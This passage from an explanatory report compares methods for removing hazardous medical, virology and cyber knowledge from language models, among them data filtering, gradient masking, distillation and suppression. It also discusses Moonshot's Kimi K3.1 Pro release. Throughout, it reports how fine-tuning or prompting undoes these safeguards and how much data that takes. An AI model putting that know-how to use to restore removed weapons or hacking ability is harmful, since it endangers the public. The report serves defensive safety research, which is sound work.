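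This is good evidence that a developer can separate medicine from biology, but Wei was worried about a boundary within subjects such as virology. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and disease as medicine, so their filter would remove the virology a vaccine researcher needs along with the rest of medicine. They acknowledge that filtering dual-use information is hard to get right. A token filter can spare a harmless paragraph next to a hazardous one, but it doesn't help when the same sentence about reverse genetics is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

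### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. To calculate this, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical articles, meaning how badly it predicted the next token. They then estimated how little computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

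$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

where each $C$ is the computing used in pretraining. They estimated $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ from a line through the results of unfiltered models of several sizes.

The researchers gave each model text in proportion to its size, so computing grows with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing the computing by 7,000 therefore divides the parameters by $\sqrt{7000} \approx 84$. Since 1,816 million divided by 84 is about 22 million, the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. For document filtering, $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, so the filtered model matches an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters.

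The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and matching its performance would mean a slowdown of only about 890-fold. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending the trend line to models smaller than any the researchers trained.

An attacker also would not need 7,000 times as much effort to restore the medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, and about nine times as much as a document-filtered one.

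The compute slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, because extra computing improved the unfiltered models' medical knowledge faster than the filtered models'. But attackers needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to bring larger models up to the level of the unfiltered model. That share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew even as both became easier to undo.

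Filtering also depends on good labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Removing far more text could make up for a poor classifier, but this made the models worse at everything.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

*Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and four co-authors, describes another approach, which tolerates labelling mistakes better. In ordinary training, each passage can adjust any of the model's weights. The gradient specifies how much each weight should change, so a developer can set parts of it to zero to control which text changes which weights.

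Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Igor Shilov did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme while also affiliated with Imperial College London, and five of his seven co-authors were at Anthropic. The method reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. The next step depends on how a classifier has labelled the text.

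| Text | Training step | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Compute the gradient as usual, then set it to zero outside the reserved part | The reserved part |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switch off the reserved part while the model reads | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Train as usual | All of them |

Suppose a model had only two weights, a reserved one of 0.50 and a general one of 0.80, and that ordinary training on a biology passage would change them by −0.02 and +0.03, to 0.48 and 0.83. Selective gradient masking would block the change to the general weight, leaving the two at 0.48 and 0.80. For other text, the method switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

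This can work even when the classifier misses some of the unwanted text. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

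$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish has many words that never appear in English, which probably makes it much easier to isolate than hazardous virology.

A harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The researchers tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology than either filter and preserved the neighbouring sciences better than the strict filter, though not as well as the weak one. It also slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, by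 about as much as training with 5% or 6% less computing would.

Masking resisted fine-tuning no better than strict filtering did. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 13 million for the RMU model. An attacker would therefore have needed about two-thirds as much biology data as the original corpus held, which was about 137 million tokens. The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so all of this evidence comes from measurements of loss. Shilov and colleagues also expect masking to share filtering's weakness when a prompt supplies the missing facts.

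Masking has an advantage for companies that want to serve vetted scientists as well as the public. One training run produces a version for each group, because the model has the full knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved part. O'Brien's proposal would require further pretraining to produce the scientists' version.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built on this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of the group worked at AE Studio, a software company, and Cloud and Cem Anil were at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds separate modules to the network and trains each on a particular kind of text, so a developer can choose which capabilities a given user gets. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, which are much closer to Wei's concerns than Spanish or general biology. They report that removing a module disabled the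 targeted ability and preserved the rest, and that the result resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. But someone still has to decide which virology goes into the module, and a vaccine researcher using the public version would lose everything in that module.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Token filtering and gradient masking are applied during pretraining, so they can't remove knowledge from an existing model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to make unlearning last. They did the work at MATS, and some were also at the University of Pennsylvania, MIT or Brown. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which finance AI safety research, funded Lee's part.

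Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost the same predictions on both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly, but under fine-tuning it regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, because its weights still held the language. A new model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied.

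Because a real developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy, the researchers instead used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, including RMU. New models trained on their outputs also resisted relearning, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the unlearning, though. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, RMU was supposed to remove multiplication and division, but it also left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and the copy of that model resisted relearning less than the others.

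Training a new model from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired it by training it to imitate its undamaged self:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.3 = 0.218$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the removal more durable but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

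That is still expensive for a frontier model. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could unlearn first at little extra cost. The method was less successful on hazardous knowledge than on languages and arithmetic. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, it slowed the return of WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged model too little, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

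Distillation makes removal last longer without making it more precise. The new model learns to imitate the unlearned one, so if RMU removed knowledge of introductory virology, the new model will lack it too.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents the latest of these methods. It comes from a group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, with no stated tie to an AI developer. Instead of discarding all the text removed by the filter, the researchers used some of it in training. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the remaining text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents.

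They compared this with document filtering, token filtering and RMU on models of the same size, with medicine again as the unwanted subject. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. The first two columns show how much each method raised the model's loss on the correct answers to medicine and biology exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A good method has a high number for medicine and a low one for biology. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered level.

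| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression reduced medical knowledge about three times as much as document filtering alone, and harmed biological knowledge only slightly more. It also made the attacker use about 20 times as much text. This is the best evidence so far that a method can be more precise and more durable than a document filter.

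Glarou and Jaggi's results are less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's. Both filters removed 20% of the tokens, and token filtering did more than twice as much damage to medicine but also more than twice as much to biology. It took only about twice as much fine-tuning to undo, whereas Rathi and Radford found a factor of about nine in a larger model. Glarou and Jaggi chose the token filter's rate to keep general performance comparable rather than to make the filter as hard as possible to undo, so another rate might have been harder to undo.

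All the attacks in the table used little training data. If medical papers are about as long as the papers in the WMDP forget set, 0.10 million tokens is roughly 16 papers and 2.09 million is roughly 340. A model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, so the facts may take longer to return. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model was still behind the document-filtered one on medical questions, but by then it was no better than the token-filtered one.

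### Larger models and narrower subjects

In the 2026 studies, filtering left a wider gap in knowledge as models grew. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues also reported that the loss on subjects they wanted to keep stayed small. These findings count against the idea that a larger model will work out what the filter removed, at least at these sizes.

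Resistance to fine-tuning did not improve in the same way. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, as the models grew ninefold, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens, while the amount needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold.

None of these models is near the size of a frontier model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filters miss. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the training data. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which suggests that larger models will need more accurate filters. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear whether larger models need more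 extensive filtering.

The scaling study that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research hoped to begin in 2026 had apparently not appeared by October. That month, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) named Rathi and Radford's paper as the most relevant work on how filtering scales. It also described how little researchers know about filtering in models trained on biological sequences. Black and colleagues had fine-tuned one such model, Evo 2, on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how effective the filter had been.

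Narrow filtering may also be less durable. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out an entire field of science can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. Glarou and Jaggi found a similar trade-off when they suppressed only medical tokens instead of whole medical documents. Suppressing only the tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but attackers needed less fine-tuning to undo it.

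## Have makers of open-weight models adopted filtering?

At least two developers have said that they removed hazardous material from an open-weight model's training data. OpenAI reused an older CBRN filter for gpt-oss in 2025. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, said it had reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing security-related training data. Moonshot also published a score for a version trained with that data, which OpenAI had not done for gpt-oss. The two versions' scores differed only slightly.

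### What a developer gives up on release

Removal is more useful to an open-weight developer than to a closed one, because the other safeguards stop working on copies the developer doesn't control. Reuters, in a story on Moonshot's announcement carried by The Indian Express, reported that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Moonshot can adjust the safeguards in its own app, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but not on copies running on other people's servers.

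Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products have to display the model's name. Fine-tuning is the attack that has worked best against every kind of removal, but forbidding it in the licence would probably not deter anyone planning a crime.

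The model's size is a bigger obstacle. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Consumer graphics cards can't run the model, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But a user doesn't need to own the hardware if another company hosts the model. Huawei has announced that two of its computing systems support it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Each host decides whether to screen requests.

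### How capable the previous model was

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that K3 achieved no full exploits (attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target), while the leading American models achieved 20 in 41 tasks.

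K3 was still dangerous in some settings. The UK institute found that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The test networks had no active defenders, so they were easier targets than most real ones. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular, which ran its own copy of K3, describes strong results on short technical tasks. K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

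Open models were also catching up. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK institute's estimate that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article written with AI assistance, that the company attributed some of this ability to security content scattered through the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final fine-tuning. It attributed the rest to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises and earns rewards. In Maier's summary, nobody had set out to teach the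 model to hack, and the skill came with broad training in programming.

Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. The model had probably still read about hacking, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started from weights that already held whatever K3 had learned about security. Some news reports leave this unclear by saying only that Moonshot removed cyber data from the "training corpus", but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* also places the removed material in mid-training and reinforcement learning.

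This is a weaker measure than the pretraining filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. They kept most of the targeted biology out of their models' training at every stage, while Moonshot withheld further training on the subject from a model that had already learned it. Moonshot's choice is understandable, because filtering K3's pretraining data would have meant pretraining the model again. Any developer that builds a series of models on one expensive base has to decide what to filter before the first model in the series, perhaps a year before it knows how capable the last one will be.

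### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and solves the task if it runs code of its choice on the target within three attempts. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

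The benchmark appears to be very small. ITHome prints scores on it for two rival models as well, 85.7% and 57.1%. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 21:

$$\frac{19}{21} = 90.5\%,\qquad \frac{18}{21} = 85.7\%,\qquad \frac{17}{21} = 81.0\%,\qquad \frac{12}{21} = 57.1\%$$

The percentages would also fit a test of 42 tasks, but 21 is the simplest explanation. If the test had 21 tasks, removing the data led the model to solve two fewer.

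Two tasks out of 21 is weak evidence that the removal did anything. Between them, the two versions would have made 42 tries and failed six. Suppose the data made no difference and the six failures fell at random. The gap would be smaller than two tasks only if each version failed exactly three times, so the chance of a gap at least as large as Moonshot's is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{21}{3}\binom{21}{3}}{\binom{42}{6}} \approx 0.66$$

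where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. A gap this large, in one direction or the other, would therefore turn up about two times in three by luck alone. The calculation is rough, because both versions attempted the same tasks and some were surely harder than others. Moonshot also saw the skill rise steadily during training, which makes it more plausible that the data mattered. Still, the published figures can't establish how much.

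The difference, if real, means a tenth fewer successes and twice as many failures. The released model's 81.0% is still a high score, and Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro is better at this work than K3 was. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot also concedes the model can still identify security flaws.

A small effect is unsurprising because filtering seems to work better on specific facts than on general skills, and Moonshot's benchmark mostly tests skill, giving the model the flawed source code and a hint. In 2025, O'Brien said he wanted to know whether a developer could filter out offensive hacking knowledge without harming a model's ordinary software engineering ability. He thought it would probably be difficult, but he had once thought the same about biology.

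Moonshot's experiment answers only half of that question. Accounts of the announcement give no programming score for the version that kept the security data, so it is impossible to tell how much removing the data hurt ordinary coding. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Any damage was evidently not severe, though a company trying to sell a programming model would have been unlikely to accept severe damage.

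The accounts also mention no attempt to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. Judging roughly from the version with the security data, an attacker who put similar data back might regain about nine points on this benchmark. Training the model only on exploit-writing might improve the skill more than Moonshot's broad training did. The attacker would need a great deal of computing power, because the model is about 400 times the size of those that O'Brien and colleagues attacked.

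### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it supported this by saying K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro safe in absolute terms.

The table gives the cybersecurity scores, in percent, that Moonshot published for K3.1 Pro and its rivals. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build a complete exploit when given a flaw. Moonshot also lists ExploitGym as a cybersecurity test. A dash marks a score missing from the table ITHome reproduces.

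| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 | – |

K3.1 Pro trails all three closed models on both shared tests, which fits Moonshot's claim. But the table can't confirm the part about three months, because Anthropic released both of its models in September. Maier also notes that the rivals' scores across the announcement come from a mix of public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. Moonshot published no score on the first two tests for the version with the security data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that version would have outscored any of the closed models.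 If it wouldn't have, Moonshot didn't need to remove the data to meet its own standard.

DeepSeek's model, also open-weight, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own benchmark, slightly better than K3.1 Pro. Someone choosing a downloadable model for hacking might therefore already have had an equal or better option. However, the two scores differ by only one task in 21, which is too little to rank the models.

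The standard has two weaknesses. It rises whenever closed models improve, so it sets no upper limit on what an open model may eventually do. It also compares models' full abilities, even though safeguards keep the public from using all of a closed model's. An open model that matched Fable three months later would offer the same skill without Fable's classifiers. The standard would make more sense if Moonshot compared its models with what the public can get closed models to do.

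Moonshot makes a serious counterargument. It says that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. One participant in an online discussion with O'Brien suggested that defenders might gain more because language models are better at spotting insecure code than at building a working exploit, which takes many steps that all have to be right. On that view, it is reasonable to publish a model that finds flaws well and exploits them a little less well. The same participant added that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously trying to protect, which a better flaw-finder won't help.

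Proposed export controls may also have influenced Moonshot. A week before the announcement, China proposed rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment, and Moonshot is not reported to have mentioned it. The timing shows only that Moonshot had a legal as well as a moral reason to be cautious about releasing a model with strong hacking abilities worldwide.

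### Who has checked

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 October. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November and posted them that day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Reuters had reported that nobody had independently verified the cyber results. No independent cyber test of K3.1 Pro appears to have come out in the days around the release, although the British and American institutes had published their tests of K3 a week after that model was announced.

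Outsiders had tested the model's general ability. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which estimates how much a model helps people in real working sessions. The ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions and does not measure hacking ability.

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can now run the missing tests. They can compare K3.1 Pro with K3, and they can fine-tune K3.1 Pro on security material to see how quickly it improves. They can't measure what the removal achieved without the version trained with the security data, which Moonshot has not released, so they would need Moonshot's help to check the most important figure in the announcement.

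### The other open-weight developers

For most other makers of open-weight models, there is too little evidence to judge how far they have adopted filtering. The table separates what developers are known to have done from what is still unknown.

| Developer | What is established about removing weapons-relevant material | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o on the pretraining data | Built its own version |
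| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Removed security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Built its own version, applied after pretraining |
| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM) | Co-wrote a risk framework that recommends intervening in the training data; whether it did so for its own models is not established | Undetermined |
| Google (Gemma), Meta (Muse), Mistral, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi (MiMo) | Nothing established for their current models | Undetermined |

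"Undetermined" differs from the fifth level, "left no public record", which would require showing that a company's publications don't mention removal. Some of these developers may well have written about it.

A brief mention of filtering wouldn't be enough to determine a company's level, because every developer filters its training data for something, even if only duplicates and spam. Placing a developer on the second level would require documentation that it targeted a hazardous subject and, ideally, of how much it removed.

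Benchmark scores can't establish whether Z.AI used filtering. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points lower than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, more than twice the effect Moonshot reports for its own knowledge removal. Z.AI may have filtered heavily, or its model may be weaker at programming, as its lower scores on several coding tests suggest.

People who follow the subject closely have the impression that open-weight developers do little filtering. O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that they were "only now barely investing" in it, and he called it the simplest approach. Someone who replied to him had seen hardly any announcements or results about data filtering from open developers. Neither had surveyed the companies systematically.

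Moonshot's case also covers only cybersecurity. Accounts of its announcement don't suggest that it removed biology or chemistry knowledge, the areas where the outside research was most encouraging. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.1 at 81.6% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 78.9%. A general biology test provides little evidence about weapons knowledge, but these scores show that an open-weight model can be about as good at some biology as closed models that have special safeguards.

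### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien had done much to show that filtering could work for open models, but by autumn 2026 he worried that companies would treat it as a robust solution. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough for an open-weight model because attackers can still supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in the prompt. His team had demonstrated both attacks in 2025.

He thought his paper was partly to blame. It had reported the limitations, but he now felt it read too much like an advertisement for filtering. In hindsight, he would have written it from the attacker's perspective, with the headline that filtering keeps a model from learning a subject but does not protect an open-weight model. He planned to write a longer account as a case study in how well-meant safety research can do harm.

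Between the two positions, O'Brien's experience with AI agents changed his view of how people would use the models, while the facts about filtering stayed the same. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with filtered models and hazardous biology. But the better a model can use a document that someone gives it, the less protection comes from filtering that document out of its training data.

His proposed standard is much higher than anything developers have tried. He wrote that a robust method would stop an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He considered this a scientific problem that developers can't solve by scaling up known techniques. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a while but would fail as models became more capable. He argued that open-weight developers should invest in tamper resistance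 immediately if they thought fears about dual-use abilities threatened their future.

A commenter on his 2025 paper had already raised a related worry, that the abilities a capable model would use to work out a dangerous method from general science are also what make it useful.

The standard also has a drawback that O'Brien's post doesn't address. A model that can't reason about virology even when given a paper on it would be useless to a vaccine laboratory, and if an open-weight developer offered a second version to registered scientists, it would lose control of that one too. The existing technique that comes closest to meeting the standard, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model, fails once an attacker fine-tunes the model.

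O'Brien did not conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. He valued open models because safety researchers can study them, and could use them for AI labour if access to commercial models became very expensive.

### The argument over Moonshot

Some who replied thought O'Brien was worried about the wrong thing. One argued that companies which use data filtering as marketing tend to release a poor model under the same name as their good one, so that they can easily pass for open developers, rather than an equally intelligent model that lacks knowledge of only one subject. If that is the pattern, whether the filter holds matters little.

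O'Brien replied that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", since its results on its own private benchmark looked weak and the news headlines left that out. But he found it hard to call K3.1 Pro inconsequential when its benchmark scores put it near Claude Fable. The commenter responded that the model was not at Fable's level, and that the concern was instead that the weights due the following month might be for a weaker model than the one Moonshot was demonstrating. The commenter called this "openwashing" and compared it with Meta's Muse Spark Open.

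As far as outsiders can tell, the release did not match the prediction. The published files have the same 2.8 trillion weights as K3, which would be unusually large for a token release. The model ranked thirteenth on Agent Arena, which is high enough to support O'Brien but also supports the commenter's view that it falls short of the best closed models. The ranking doesn't show whether Agent Arena ran the downloadable files or Moonshot's own service, so someone would have to compare the two to settle the question.

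Another participant, who had been pessimistic about filtering, had become more optimistic, the reverse of O'Brien's shift. The two views are compatible, because filtering can be the best available protection for an open model, as the comparisons with unlearning suggest, and still be far too weak against someone with the relevant papers and a few chips.

### What researchers still need to work out

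A paper by Casper, O'Brien, and colleagues sets out sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems cover training data, training algorithms, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring what happens to models after release. Several are directly relevant to what Moonshot did.

Researchers still can't explain why filtering has succeeded in some projects and failed in others, and Moonshot's announcement helps little. According to reports of the announcement, Moonshot named the two stages where it removed data, but not how it recognised that data or how much there was. Researchers also don't know how a filter's scope should change as models grow. K3.1 Pro is far larger than any model in the published filtering experiments, and Moonshot's result is one of very few at that scale. It can't be compared with the others because it concerns a different subject and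 a later stage of training.

O'Brien wants developers to work on tamper resistance first. To measure it, they have to attack their own models before release and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Moonshot was well placed to run such a test because it already had a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security data. It could have fine-tuned the released version on that same data and counted the steps until the two scored alike. Other developers would have learned more about the value of removal from that count than from the 9.5-point gap.

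## How much did the outside work shape what the labs did?

Outside researchers gave the labs WMDP, a test that at least four developers have used, and evidence that unlearning was unreliable. Their work probably didn't lead the labs to filter pretraining data. OpenAI was almost certainly removing CBRN material from its pretraining data before WMDP came out, and Anthropic had very probably run its filtering experiment before *Deep Ignorance* was published.

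### What happened first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Cut-off date for GPT-4o's pretraining data |
| Early March 2024 | Li and colleagues release WMDP; outside testers start work on early versions of GPT-4o |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI discloses that it filtered CBRN material out of GPT-4o's data |
| September–October 2024 | Łucki and colleagues, then Deeb and Roger, publish attacks on unlearning |
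| February–May 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content from the data of new models |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, reusing GPT-4o's CBRN filters |
| 8 August 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues post *Deep Ignorance* |
| 19 August 2025 | Anthropic publishes its filtering experiment |
| 24 October 2026 | Moonshot announces that it removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training |

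OpenAI almost certainly chose its filters before Li and colleagues released WMDP on 5 March 2024, although it disclosed them five months afterward. Developers filter text before pretraining on it, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives October 2023 as the cut-off for the model's data. It also says that outside testers began trying early versions in early March 2024, and those versions could already take in and produce both speech and text.

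*Deep Ignorance* came out three days after gpt-oss, so it could not have caused OpenAI's filtering. By then, METR and SecureBio had reviewed OpenAI's attacks on a nearly finished version of the model. Wallace and colleagues do cite *Deep Ignorance* and give the preprint's address, so they probably added the citation after the release.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their study 11 days after *Deep Ignorance* and describe the two as concurrent. The dates support this, since 11 days would have been very little time to compare six kinds of classifier, run one over a pretraining corpus, pretrain several pairs of models and write up the results.

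*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, also uses the word "concurrently" for the developers who had mentioned filtering. It cites six company documents, all from 2025, which cover Gemma 3, Llama 4, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss, OpenAI's deep research tool, and o3 and o4-mini together. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-4o came exactly a year before *Deep Ignorance*, so in OpenAI's case "concurrently" gives the outside study too much credit.

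These dates show only what a publication could have caused. Researchers share drafts and talk at conferences, so someone at OpenAI or Anthropic may have known about either project months before it was public. Private contact could explain Anthropic's timing more easily than OpenAI's, because OpenAI would have had to learn about the benchmark before it was finished for it to influence GPT-4o's filter.

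### An idea that came partly from companies

Helen Ngo and six co-authors at Cohere, a language model developer, wrote the 2021 filtering proposal that Li and colleagues cited. They suggested using a language model to find harmful documents in web text so that developers could remove them. Google treated toxic text in the training data of PaLM 2, its 2023 model, and Chen and colleagues cite this as a precedent. Neither project was about weapons, but a company that already removes one kind of harmful text could think of removing another without an outside study.

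The WMDP paper gave labs little reason to filter pretraining data. Li and colleagues objected that fine-tuning could undo filtering, and pointed out that most people who use a model have no say in how its developer prepares the data. A lab that followed their advice in 2024 would have chosen unlearning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic worked on the pretraining data.

### The test that labs borrowed

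WMDP has been adopted more widely than RMU, the method published with it. Li and colleagues meant WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge and to test how well methods remove it. Anthropic used it for both purposes.

Chen and colleagues relied on the outside researchers' benchmark to choose between filters and thresholds, as well as for Anthropic's final figure. With a different test of harmful knowledge, they might have chosen differently.

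OpenAI used WMDP for the opposite purpose, as training material in its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. This made sense for estimating the worst case, but a model trained on the questions can no longer be tested on them. The training data also included several other datasets, so the paper's results can't show how much the WMDP questions contributed.

Amazon has used WMDP as an ordinary safety test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assessed what was then the company's most capable model. WMDP was one of the automated tests for CBRN risk, according to *Amazon Nova Premier*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Six months later Amazon charted WMDP biology and chemistry scores for three of its models in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). For the newest model, it showed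 the highest score from three reasoning settings, which makes the chart less likely to understate what the model knows.

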